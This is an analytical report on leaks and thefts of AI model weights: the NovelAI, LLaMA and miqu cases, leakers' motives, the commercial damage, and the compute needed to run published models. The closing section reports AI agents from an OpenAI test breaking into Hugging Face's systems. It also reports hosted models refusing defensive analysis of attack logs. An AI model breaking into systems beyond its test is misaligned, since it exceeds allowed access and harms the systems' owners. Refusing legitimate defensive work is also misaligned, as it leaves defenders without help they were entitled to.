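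The best evidence of how far the leak reached comes from China, where policy, language and payment barriers had kept nearly everyone from using NovelAI. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong collected 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a Chinese art-commission website. They compared full-length drawings of anime characters, which the leaked model could produce, with wallpapers, which it was unlikely to produce well. Subtracting the change in wallpapers from the change in character drawings should remove the effect of anything that influenced both, such as the start of a school term.

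After the leak, the average price of character drawings fell by about 47%, orders rose by about 235% and revenue rose by about 76%, according to Zhang and colleagues' results. They report the changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms. If they were percentages, the fall in price and the rise in orders would have reduced revenue by about 20%.

The comparison covers only two kinds of drawing. The leak was probably not the only cause, because other free anime models appeared in the same months. Still, changes this large suggest that free anime models came into wide use in China within a few months, and the leaked model was an early and popular example.

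Anlatan stayed in business and replaced the model. A user guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, identifies the leaked model as version 1 and dates version 3 to November 2023. Around the end of 2024, the company itself put the main parts of version 1 online, in NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*. It called the model "our oldest anime model" and allowed research and personal use of the weights.

### LLaMA, March 2023

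Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. A GitHub user, who may or may not have been the leaker, then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page, saying this would save Meta bandwidth.

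In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, said of the leak that Meta had been giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and had planned to make it open anyway. Outsiders could not have been sure of that plan, since Meta's announcement gave preventing misuse as a reason for the restrictions. As Nevo understood it, a single person who had the weights published them because they could and wanted to.

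Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or helped people download them, but kept giving LLaMA to researchers. In June the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta's precautions in a letter to the company. In July Meta released Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially.

Nobody knows how many people downloaded the torrent, because torrents have no central register, but the software that followed gives some idea of the interest. On 10 March a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each weight in about four bits, which shrank the model to roughly 3.5 gigabytes. Three days later researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the same model that they had trained, for less than $600, to follow instructions. Vicuna, a chatbot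 based on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, came out at the end of the month and cost about $300 to train.

LLaMA's licence did not allow the makers of models built from it to pass on Meta's weights, so Vicuna's team published a "delta", the difference between each new weight and the original. If training changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the file contained 0.03. Users then added the delta to their own copy of LLaMA. This complied with the licence but made the leaked copies more useful, because anyone who had the torrent could build Vicuna from it.

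The effects of the leak are hard to separate from those of Meta's own access programme. University researchers could get LLaMA legitimately, and Meta said in July that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. Much of the early work would probably have happened without the leak, though fewer hobbyists could have joined in.

### The Mistral model posted as "miqu", January 2024

On 28 January 2024 an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model with 70 billion parameters on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon noticed that the model's answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a hosted service.

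Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said it was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 and distributed quite openly. He also said the leaked copy carried a watermark, but did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

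Mistral's response was mild. Mensch proposed a change to the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster consider crediting the company. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo read this as tongue-in-cheek and as a sign that Mistral did not regard the leak as a catastrophe.

Miqu Dev had posted only compressed versions of the model, the largest of which used about five bits per weight. These could run but were awkward to train further, so another user converted the weights to a 16-bit format. The conversion could not restore the lost precision, but it let people use standard training and merging software. Hobbyists then made versions for fiction and role-play, such as MiquMaid and Midnight Miqu. One user built a 120-billion-parameter model by interleaving miqu's layers with copies of themselves. As with NovelAI, there is no reliable count of the derived models.

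### Leaks and thefts

In 2024, RAND counted "arguably two" leaks of leading models. These are LLaMA and the Mistral model, miqu, since RAND's footnote cites press reports about both. RAND probably wrote "arguably" because of miqu. Nevo described LLaMA as at or close to the frontier, but miqu as similar to Mistral Medium, which was not the company's most capable model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed theft despite these leaks, because a leak doesn't have to involve theft. Somebody with approved access to LLaMA could download it legitimately and then break the licence by sharing it. The employee Mensch blamed worked for a customer that had received the files from Mistral.

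Hackers stole NovelAI's weights, and the company confirmed the breach within days, but the case is harder to fit within the scope of Bengio, Clare and colleagues' work or RAND's. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks, and NovelAI's model could only draw anime. RAND concentrates on large language models and similar systems, and leaves out models whose weights are not critical to secure.

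| Leak | How the publisher got the weights | A leading general-purpose model? | A theft by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Broke into the company's systems | No | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably through Meta's access programme for researchers | Yes, or close to it | No |
| miqu, 2024 | Through a customer of Mistral, according to the company | Arguably | No |

As far as is publicly known, nobody has broken into a frontier developer and published its best model. Someone did this to a small developer in 2022, three days after it put its new model on sale.

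The leaks from Anthropic and Mistral in 2026 exposed code, not weights. Stolen code can help a thief reach the weights, because programmers often leave passwords and access keys in it. GitGuardian's *Grafana and GitHub Breached* reports that private repositories contain six times as many of these credentials as public ones.

The leaks of LLaMA and miqu fit the earlier point that the risk grows as more people have access. Nevo doubts that the head of a frontier company could name even 50 employees who each had at most a 2% chance of stealing the weights, and even with 50 such people, the chance of a leak could be as high as 64%. Meta and Mistral took a larger risk by giving weights to outsiders they could not supervise.

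### Which motives fit

There is very little reason to think a state published any of these models. Publishing a model that Meta was already giving to thousands of researchers, or one that Mistral described as old, would have done little damage to a rival country, and NovelAI had no strategic importance. Nobody has produced evidence that a government was involved, and it is hard to see what one would have gained, though an anonymous post could always come from a government.

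Extortion doesn't explain the leaks much better. No ransom demand has become public in any of the three cases. A company might keep a demand quiet, but extortionists who publish after a refusal usually want future victims to know, and no known gang took credit. The NovelAI hackers could have made some money by selling the model privately to a competitor, but they released it three days after the launch, so they can't have spent long looking for a buyer unless they had stolen it earlier.

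There is some support for activism as a motive. NovelAI was charging for a model built from free software and from pictures whose artists had mostly not agreed to their use, and people were complaining about this before the leak. An activist could easily have concluded that the model belonged to everyone, but this evidence is circumstantial, and no well-known manifesto accompanied the files. The GitHub proposal about LLaMA reads more like a joke at Meta's expense than a political statement. The only account of the motive for the miqu leak is Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic", which suggests an admirer who wanted to share the model, but Mensch had a reason to make the leak sound harmless.

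A simpler explanation is that some people publish things for fun or for other users' gratitude. Nevo says that hackers with few resources are usually after money or "the lols", and that amusement is a surprisingly common motive. Amusement would explain the LLaMA and miqu leaks at least as well as a commitment to open AI would, though it doesn't fall under any of the three cases for publication.

Amusement could be enough because the leakers had so little to lose. Invented numbers can illustrate this using the earlier rule (wD + I + R > X + P). Someone with approved access to LLaMA gave up almost no exclusive value by publishing it, since thousands of others could get it, so X might be 0.1. The leaker might also have expected little trouble from a company that was sharing the model so freely, so P might be 0.2. If the fun of publishing added 0.5 to the left side and everything else there were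 zero, the left side would be 0.5 and the right side 0.3, so the leaker would publish. A low P would have been a fair guess, since no one is publicly known to have faced charges over any of the three leaks.

The same person would need a much stronger motive to publish a frontier model stolen today, sixteen times as strong if X were 5 and P were 3. The models that leaked were also far weaker than today's, and the smaller ones could run on a home computer, so a leaker could expect grateful hobbyists to use them. Kimi K3, which few hobbyists could run, is about 365 times the size of the NovelAI file on Hugging Face. The three leaks are therefore good evidence that people will publish a model for trivial reasons when they lose nothing by doing so, but much weaker evidence of what a thief would do after taking a serious risk to get something valuable.

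### Thefts that nobody sees

All three leaks are known because the models became public. A theft can go unnoticed if the thief keeps the model secret, so counting known cases overstates how often thieves publish.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that thieves publish a share s of the models they steal, that everyone notices a published model, and that a hoarded theft becomes known with probability h. The published share of known thefts will then tend towards

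s / (s + h(1 − s)).

If thieves publish 10% of stolen models and 5% of the other thefts become known, published models account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9), or about 69%, of known thefts. An observer would conclude that most thieves publish, even though 90% keep what they steal. Nobody knows how often thefts of unpublished models really become known, but the rate could well be lower than 5% for the best-resourced states, whose attacks seldom become public, according to RAND's experts.

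This bias affects comparisons between publishing and hoarding more than comparisons between kinds of publisher, because a published model is visible whether a state, an activist or a bored student posted it. The main problem in comparing publishers is that there are only three cases. Even if investigators could show that no state was behind any of the three leaks, and the three were a random sample, states could still account for as much as 63% of all such publications. At that rate, a sample of three would contain no state about one time in twenty.

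## How much publication would cost the robbed company

A state that publishes a stolen model to hurt its developer expects publication to do heavy damage, and an extortionist's threat to publish works only if the developer expects that too. The models leaked so far earned their developers too little to show whether it would. Better evidence comes from companies that lawfully released models nearly as capable as the best closed ones, and from a leak of Anthropic's code in March 2026.

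### How the company could lose money

Some customers would move to cheaper hosts. A company that hosts a free model doesn't have to pay for its development. The only costs that matter to it are "GPUs and energy", according to Ameya Karnitkar, whose company measures AI use (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Anthropic also has to recover its research costs. Customers could switch to a stolen copy more easily than to a competitor's model, because their existing instructions and software would work with it almost unchanged.

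The developer might cut its prices to stop customers leaving, but it would then earn less from every customer, including those who would have stayed anyway. Investors might worry more about whether the company could protect its next model than about the lost sales. Competitors could study the model's architecture and train their own models on as many of its answers as they liked, without the account bans that hinder distillation.

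Anthropic lists several of these dangers in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for a planned share sale. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company warns that copying could make its models less distinctive and let competitors offer cheaper products. Anthropic's response to the risk is better evidence than this warning, because a prospectus lists almost everything that could go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a new model to improve its protection against weight theft. A month is a long delay in such a competitive industry, though Anthropic may have worried more about misuse of a stolen model than about lost sales.

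### What would limit the loss

A business with a legal department is unlikely to run its products on files it knows are stolen. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 agent ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It could admit this because Moonshot had released the weights. American law lets owners sue companies that knowingly use their stolen trade secrets. This protection may weaken once a secret is widely available online. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against posting a program for copying DVDs, because the secret in it had probably spread too widely to still be a trade secret. But few banks or hospitals would risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would treat a stolen AI model the same way.

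Private users might be less careful, but few could run a frontier model themselves, so they would need a host. Even lawful hosts can run short of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for that reason three days after it launched Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A host hiding from the police would find it even harder to rent enough chips, and would lack the economies of scale that Banerjee mentions.

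Customers also pay for things that are not in the weights. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, says that companies have built Claude Code into their systems for testing and releasing software, and that a change of model doesn't easily displace it. The note estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open-weight models to take over more repetitive, automated work, but closed developers to do better in tools such as Claude Code, where they may be able to train on user feedback. A stolen copy would get none of that training.

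The developer can also release a better model, sometimes very soon. Going by the launch dates in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only 12 days before Fable 5. If a thief had published Opus 4.8 on its launch day, it would have been only Anthropic's second-best public model within two weeks.

### What happened after DeepSeek R1

Lawful releases of open-weight models are the closest thing to an experiment on how much publication would cost the robbed company. A lawfully released model should attract more customers than a stolen one because businesses can use it openly. But it should also be a weaker substitute for the closed models it competes with, because it only resembles them, while a stolen model would be identical to the original.

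DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping about $590 billion off its market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history. By late June the shares had reached a new record high.

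R1 competed more directly with OpenAI than with Nvidia, but OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded. At the end of March, OpenAI announced an investment of up to $40 billion that valued it at $300 billion, nearly twice its valuation the previous October. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue rose from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, while Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. R1 may still have taken some customers from both companies, but when revenue is growing this fast, a loss of a few percent is nearly impossible to see from outside.

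The effect on prices is also hard to isolate. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost 63% less to use than its predecessor. But OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so it may have planned a lower price anyway.

Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because R1 led investors to think that companies could build strong models with fewer chips. A stolen model would give them no reason to think this, because the theft would not change what the model had cost to train, and the people who downloaded it would still need chips to run it. Investors would learn only that the company had failed to protect its files. The fall in Nvidia's shares is therefore a poor guide to how the wider market would react to a theft.

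### What happened after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the launch revived doubts about America's enormous spending on AI infrastructure. The day after the announcement, TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, fell 7%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%. Nvidia was down 1.2% by early afternoon in New York.

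Gordon notes that chip shares were already falling before the announcement. The Chinese research outlet 海豚研究 (2026) also mentions an interest rate rise in South Korea and geopolitical problems, which had led investors to reduce their borrowing. The largest fall Gordon reports was almost 30%, at Z.ai, another Chinese developer of open-weight models. A free model most harms companies that sell something similar and have fewer other advantages, so publishing a stolen American model might hurt Z.ai or Moonshot more than the company that made it.

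K3 was cheaper than the best American models, but far from free. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in one comparison of text answers while costing 40% less, and predicts that K3 would put pressure on American companies' prices. Quartz (2026) placed K3's price near Anthropic's middle tier.

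There is some evidence that customers move to open-weight models when they lawfully can. DoorDash, an American delivery company, was giving "lower-level work" to Kimi models by July. In the week of K3's launch, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, all came from Chinese companies. But OpenRouter's users are probably among the least loyal customers in the industry, because the site exists to make switching easy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models but acknowledged that it would shield American developers from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

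Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, when K3 came out, which at first sight suggests that K3 did the company some harm. Revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). It reached $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from over 140% to about 45%.

But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains the slowdown without mentioning K3. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, Fable's rules on keeping users' data put some people off, and OpenAI had released an impressive model. Some people also thought AI use dips in the summer.

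OpenAI's results support this explanation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, an annual rate of about $27 billion. By late August, about six weeks after K3's launch, You and Bye put the annual rate at over $40 billion. The two figures may be calculated slightly differently, but a rise this large would be surprising if customers were leaving closed models in large numbers. Anthropic probably lost more business to OpenAI than to Moonshot.

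### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A customer has little reason to use a stolen model if a lawful free one is just as good. The damage from publishing a model therefore depends on how much longer it would have stayed ahead of open-weight models. Suppose open-weight models trail closed models by four months, and a thief publishes a closed model two months after its launch. An equally good lawful model would have been free two months later anyway, so publication gives customers a free model of that quality only two months early. If the gap were eight months, they would get one six months early.

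K3 shows how hard the gap is to measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, judged it comparable to the seven-week-old Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which some closed models scored close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the newest frontier models.

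Estimates of the average gap vary for the same reason. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* report the UK institute's figures.

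| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| UK institute, start of 2025 (The Decoder) | Cyber abilities | 6–10 months |
| UK institute, reported August 2026 (Semafor) | Cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
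| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |

Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen, so the true gap may be longer than four months. The gap also seems to be longer for cyberattacks than for general work. A stolen model could stay attractive to criminals for months after ordinary customers had something just as good, so publication might do the developer little commercial harm and still be dangerous.

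### The leak of Claude Code

Claude Code is perhaps Anthropic's most popular product. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update. The file pointed to an archive of about 1,900 files containing the tool's 500,000 lines of source code. Within hours, people had copied the code across GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. An early version had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

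Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, explains that some of Claude Code's abilities come from its "harness", the software that gives the model instructions for using other tools and limits what it may do. A competitor could study the harness to improve its own. The leaked files also revealed Anthropic's plans, because they contained dozens of unreleased features that seemed finished, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

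Axios thought the leak would not sink Anthropic, and it did no visible damage. The leak happened on the last day of the first quarter, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the second. Revenue might have grown faster without the leak, but the loss can't have been very large.

This is limited evidence about leaked weights, because the leaked harness does nothing without a model. Anyone who wanted it to work as it does in Claude Code still had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude, and a better free harness could increase demand for the model. Leaked weights would replace the model itself, which customers pay for each time they use it. But the case does support PitchBook's view of why customers stay with Claude Code. If the product's main advantage had been secret code, competitors should have been able to take much of its business once they had read it.

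### An estimate

A simple estimate of the sales lost is

annual revenue at risk × share of customers who would switch × months until the model is outdated ÷ 12.

A model counts as outdated here once a lawful free model is as good or its developer has released something clearly better. Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, a little less than Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and half of it comes from the stolen model, so $30 billion a year is at risk. If customers who account for 5% of that revenue would switch, and the model is outdated after four months, the loss is $30 billion × 0.05 × 4 ÷ 12, or $500 million. The shares in the table are guesses.

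| Case | Share that switches | Months | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses stay away and a better model comes soon | 1% | 2 | $50 million |
| Middle case | 5% | 4 | $500 million |
| Large hosts offer the stolen model openly from countries that tolerate it | 30% | 8 | $6 billion |

In the middle case, the developer loses about three days' revenue. That would not delay its next model much, so a hostile state would get little of what it wanted. The $1 billion loss in the earlier extortion example lies between the middle case and the worst one. Lost profit would be smaller than lost sales, because the developer would no longer have to run the model for customers who had left. If it were short of chips, it could use the freed ones to serve other customers.

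The developer probably wouldn't cut its prices in the middle case. A 10% cut for everyone would cost $1 billion over the four months to keep customers worth at most $500 million. In the worst case, the same cut would pay for itself if it kept just over a quarter of the customers who would otherwise leave. Publication would therefore lower prices generally only if many customers were willing to use a stolen model.

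The formula leaves out investors' reaction, which could cost the company more than the lost sales. If investors valued the company at $1 trillion, a 2% fall in its value would be $20 billion. Such a fall may be temporary, as Nvidia's was, but it would do lasting harm if the company were about to raise money, because the company would have to sell its shares for less. An extortionist who understood this would threaten to publish the model just before the share sale.

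The loss could be larger if the stolen model were unreleased. Suppose that a thief publishes a model three months before its planned launch, and that lawful free models would catch up four months after the launch. The stolen model would then be the best free one for seven months. More customers might switch to it, since they couldn't lawfully buy anything as good until the launch. If 20% left the developer's current model for it, the developer would lose $30 billion × 0.2 × 7 ÷ 12, or $3.5 billion.

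The developer could not respond as usual by releasing a better model, because the leaked model is the one it had been planning to release. It could launch that model early. If the share of customers switching fell back to 5% as a result, the loss would fall to $875 million. But a developer that had delayed the launch because its safeguards weren't ready would have to choose between losing customers and launching before they were ready.

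Competitors could also use the model to speed up their own research, and the developer might lose its lead for much longer than seven months. This is the kind of loss a hostile state would most like to cause. But a thief with enough chips would also give up the most by publishing such a model.

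## Whether publication makes the spread complete

The commercial damage from a published model may be over within months, but the files stay available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Publication gives everyone access to the files, but far fewer people could run a large model, and fewer still could run it at scale.

### What publication changes

After a secret theft, nobody else gets the model unless a holder sells it or gives it away, or somebody steals it again. Each of these takes time and some trust, so the number of holders tends to grow slowly. If one thief has a copy and each holder has a 20% chance a year of passing it to one more, there would be about 2.5 holders on average after five years. After publication, there could be thousands within days, without any of them needing the thief's consent.

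If a stolen model has only two or three holders, a government can spy on them, bargain with them, arrest them or raid the building where they keep the machines. The government has to know about the theft first, though, and a raid may miss a copy. After publication, even the thief's full cooperation would not take the model away from anyone who had downloaded it.

Secrecy may not last, though. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance a year of publishing the model, or of losing it to someone who does. The 5% figure is invented, like the 20% above. With one holder, the chance of publication within five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With five holders from the start, it is about 72%. Private sales therefore make eventual publication more likely, although the model would be older by then.

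Anthropic said in its July 2026 statement on open-weight models that it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this argument, but the point about withdrawal is hard to dispute. The statement is about models that developers choose to release, but it applies equally to stolen models that are published.

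A thief who keeps the model secret has to remove its safety training without outside help. Once the model is published, one skilled person can remove the safety training and post the altered version for everyone else to download.

### Who gains access

Some of the people who download a stolen model would soon have had something similar anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how much a release adds for different groups. Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ a year, by whatever route: developing one, stealing one, distilling one, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a competitor's release. If the rate is constant, the chance that the group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Release raises that chance to 1, so the gain is

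e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, is 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. For defenders, such as the many people who maintain software and protect networks, the rate is 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. The rate is near zero for opportunists, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get, because they have almost no other route.

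| Group | λ | Gain at three months | Gain at one year | Gain at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 79 points | 39 points | 6 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 84 points | 50 points | 12 points |
| Opportunists | near 0 | almost 100 | almost 100 | almost 100 |

The gains are in percentage points. Commey chose the rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. The model describes a developer deciding whether to release its own work, and the extension to thieves is this report's, not Commey's. The formula still applies because a download adds the same access whoever posted the files.

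On these assumptions, publication adds most for people with the fewest other ways to get the model. A petty criminal who could never have stolen it depends on publication for nearly all access, whereas an intelligence service that could have stolen it gains relatively little from publication after a year or two.

The assumption that opportunists have almost no other route is doubtful, because lawful open-weight models trail closed ones by months and anyone can download them. If a free model as good as the stolen one takes eight months to appear on average, the rate is 1.5 a year. Everyone could use that model, so no group's λ could be below 1.5, and no group's gain at one year could exceed e^(−1.5), or about 22 points. If the average were 16 months, the limit would be 47 points. The figure of almost 100 is realistic only for a stolen model with some ability that free models will lack for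 years.

Commey also multiplies each group's gain by how useful the model is to that group. The baseline values are 1.10 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which brings the gains at one year to 0.43 and 0.47, so defenders still gain slightly more. In another of Commey's examples, the model is five times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, and the adversaries gain more even though they would have found a substitute much sooner.

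### Having the files, running them and running them at scale

The baseline also assumes that people can use a released model immediately. Commey has a version in which sophisticated adversaries and defenders can each face a delay after the release before they can use the model. The delay could be long for someone who lacks the hardware to run a very large model.

Kimi K3 is still a good example of the scale, and others are now about as large. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax announced an open-weight model with 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026). Anyone with a large hard drive can store K3's 1.56 terabytes, but volunteers who posted compressed copies on Hugging Face wrote that most people wouldn't be able to run them. They meant the files partly as an archive for when hardware or software catches up.

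The full model needs a server with enough fast memory. AMD (2026), a chip maker, had K3 working on one server with eight of its MI355X chips by the day Moonshot released the weights. The weights took up about 191 of each chip's 288 gibibytes of memory, and a single conversation of the maximum length, a million tokens, would take about 14 more. The server completed a standard test of 1,319 school mathematics problems, but AMD made no claims about its speed. The guide to running K3 with vLLM, a free program for serving models, lists eight such chips, or eight of Nvidia's GB300, as the minimum and recommends several servers for production traffic.

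The user can rent the chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an Nvidia B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, so eight would cost about $87 an hour, or $2,100 a day. Hyperstack, a chip rental company, reported running K3 in July for $64 an hour at spot prices, which are for spare capacity. A small criminal gang could afford either price for a few days.

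Compression lowers the requirements further by storing each weight less precisely. Unsloth, which makes compressed versions of open-weight models, offers Moonshot AI's K3 in versions of 861 and 594 gigabytes. It reports "top-1 accuracy" of about 90% for the larger version and 79% for the smaller. This apparently measures how often the compressed model's first choice of next token matches the original's. A Mac Studio desktop computer can run K3 when connected to a second device with 128 gigabytes of memory.

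People have also run compressed versions on the kind of servers that can be rented, using fewer or older chips. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* describes two versions that worked on one server with eight of Nvidia's older H100 chips and two terabytes of ordinary memory. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, the most compressed version produced 36 tokens per second on four B200 chips. The table multiplies the number of chips by EconoTimes's November prices and leaves out any charge for extra memory.

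| What someone wants to run | Chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed version on older chips | 8 H100 | $24 |
| The most compressed version | 4 B200 | $38 |
| The full model on one server | 8 B300 | $87 |
| The full model on Moonshot's recommended system | 64, priced as B300 | $694 |

Running a server for one person at $38 an hour and 36 tokens per second costs about $294 per million tokens, roughly twenty times the $15 that Moonshot charges for output from the full model. A company can spread the cost of its chips over many customers at once. But someone who wants help with one crime might need only a few million tokens, and $294 per million would not deter them.

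The last row comes from Moonshot's guidance, which Commey cites to show that a model anyone can download can still be very hard to use. Sixty-four chips would cost about $6 million a year to rent. A company that wanted to compete with the developer's hosted service would need many systems of that size, and so would a state that wanted thousands of copies working on AI research. Both would still have to find the chips after downloading the published files.

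Limited computing power constrains some harms much more than others. One slow copy could be enough for someone who wants advice on making a biological weapon or breaking into a particular network. Defrauding millions of people or speeding up a national research programme takes more capacity. Governments keep some influence over these larger uses after publication, because they can restrict chip exports and require cloud companies to check what their biggest customers are running. They would find it very hard to detect a compressed copy on somebody's own desktop.

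More people will be able to run a stolen model as memory gets cheaper, but by then lawful models may be better. *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta has released a model for desktop computers, although it needs a terabyte of memory. Most people who could eventually run an old stolen model at home would probably prefer a newer lawful one. The old model would still matter if it could do something dangerous that developers had kept out of lawful releases.

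### If better answers need more computing

Stolen weights could also become less useful if models need more computing power for each answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers what would happen if developers stopped enlarging initial training runs and improved their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each question.

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute (10 to the power of 0.7). A hundredfold increase in inference, which makes each answer a hundred times as expensive, would therefore be worth about 25 times as much training. A thief who steals the weights but can't afford the extra inference gets a model that performs as if the developer had spent about a twenty-fifth as much on training. Paying for that inference and running the model as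 widely as the leading companies run theirs would cost far more than the theft saved on training.

Ord concludes that if much of a model's ability came from computing power that users had to pay for, it would matter less whether developers secured their weights, and open-weight models would be both less useful and less dangerous. The same should hold for stolen models that somebody publishes, because people could download the files but would still have to pay for the computing power.

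The argument depends on training having stalled at about the level of GPT-4, and that hasn't happened. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found that extra inference had brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science over the previous year, but that more computing power for initial training also continued to improve models. Ord's point about the cost of inference still holds, but the weights have probably become more valuable as well.

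Developers can also use extra inference during training. They let a model work on problems for a long time, then train a new model to reach the same answers more directly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which searched through possible moves, learned to predict the results of that search, and then searched again from that better starting point. Someone who stole the weights of a model trained this way would get the benefit of all that computing without paying for it.

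High inference costs are a much smaller problem for a criminal with one target, who may need only a few answers, than for a business with millions of customers. Ord notes that someone could spend an enormous amount of inference on a small number of important tasks. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the cost of one long run on a "cyber range", a simulated network that testers ask a model to break into. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Running a stolen model on a private server would cost more, because a small user lacks the hosts' economies of scale, and a real attack involves other expenses.

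### Whether defenders gain as well

The companies that signed the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and publication would seem to give defenders such models. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders gain more from publication than sophisticated adversaries do, 50 points against 39 at one year, because defenders have fewer other ways to get a good model.

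An incident in July 2026 shows why a defender might want the weights. AI agents from a test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face's response team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey says the team first tried commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, which also kept the records private. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse defensive work like this.

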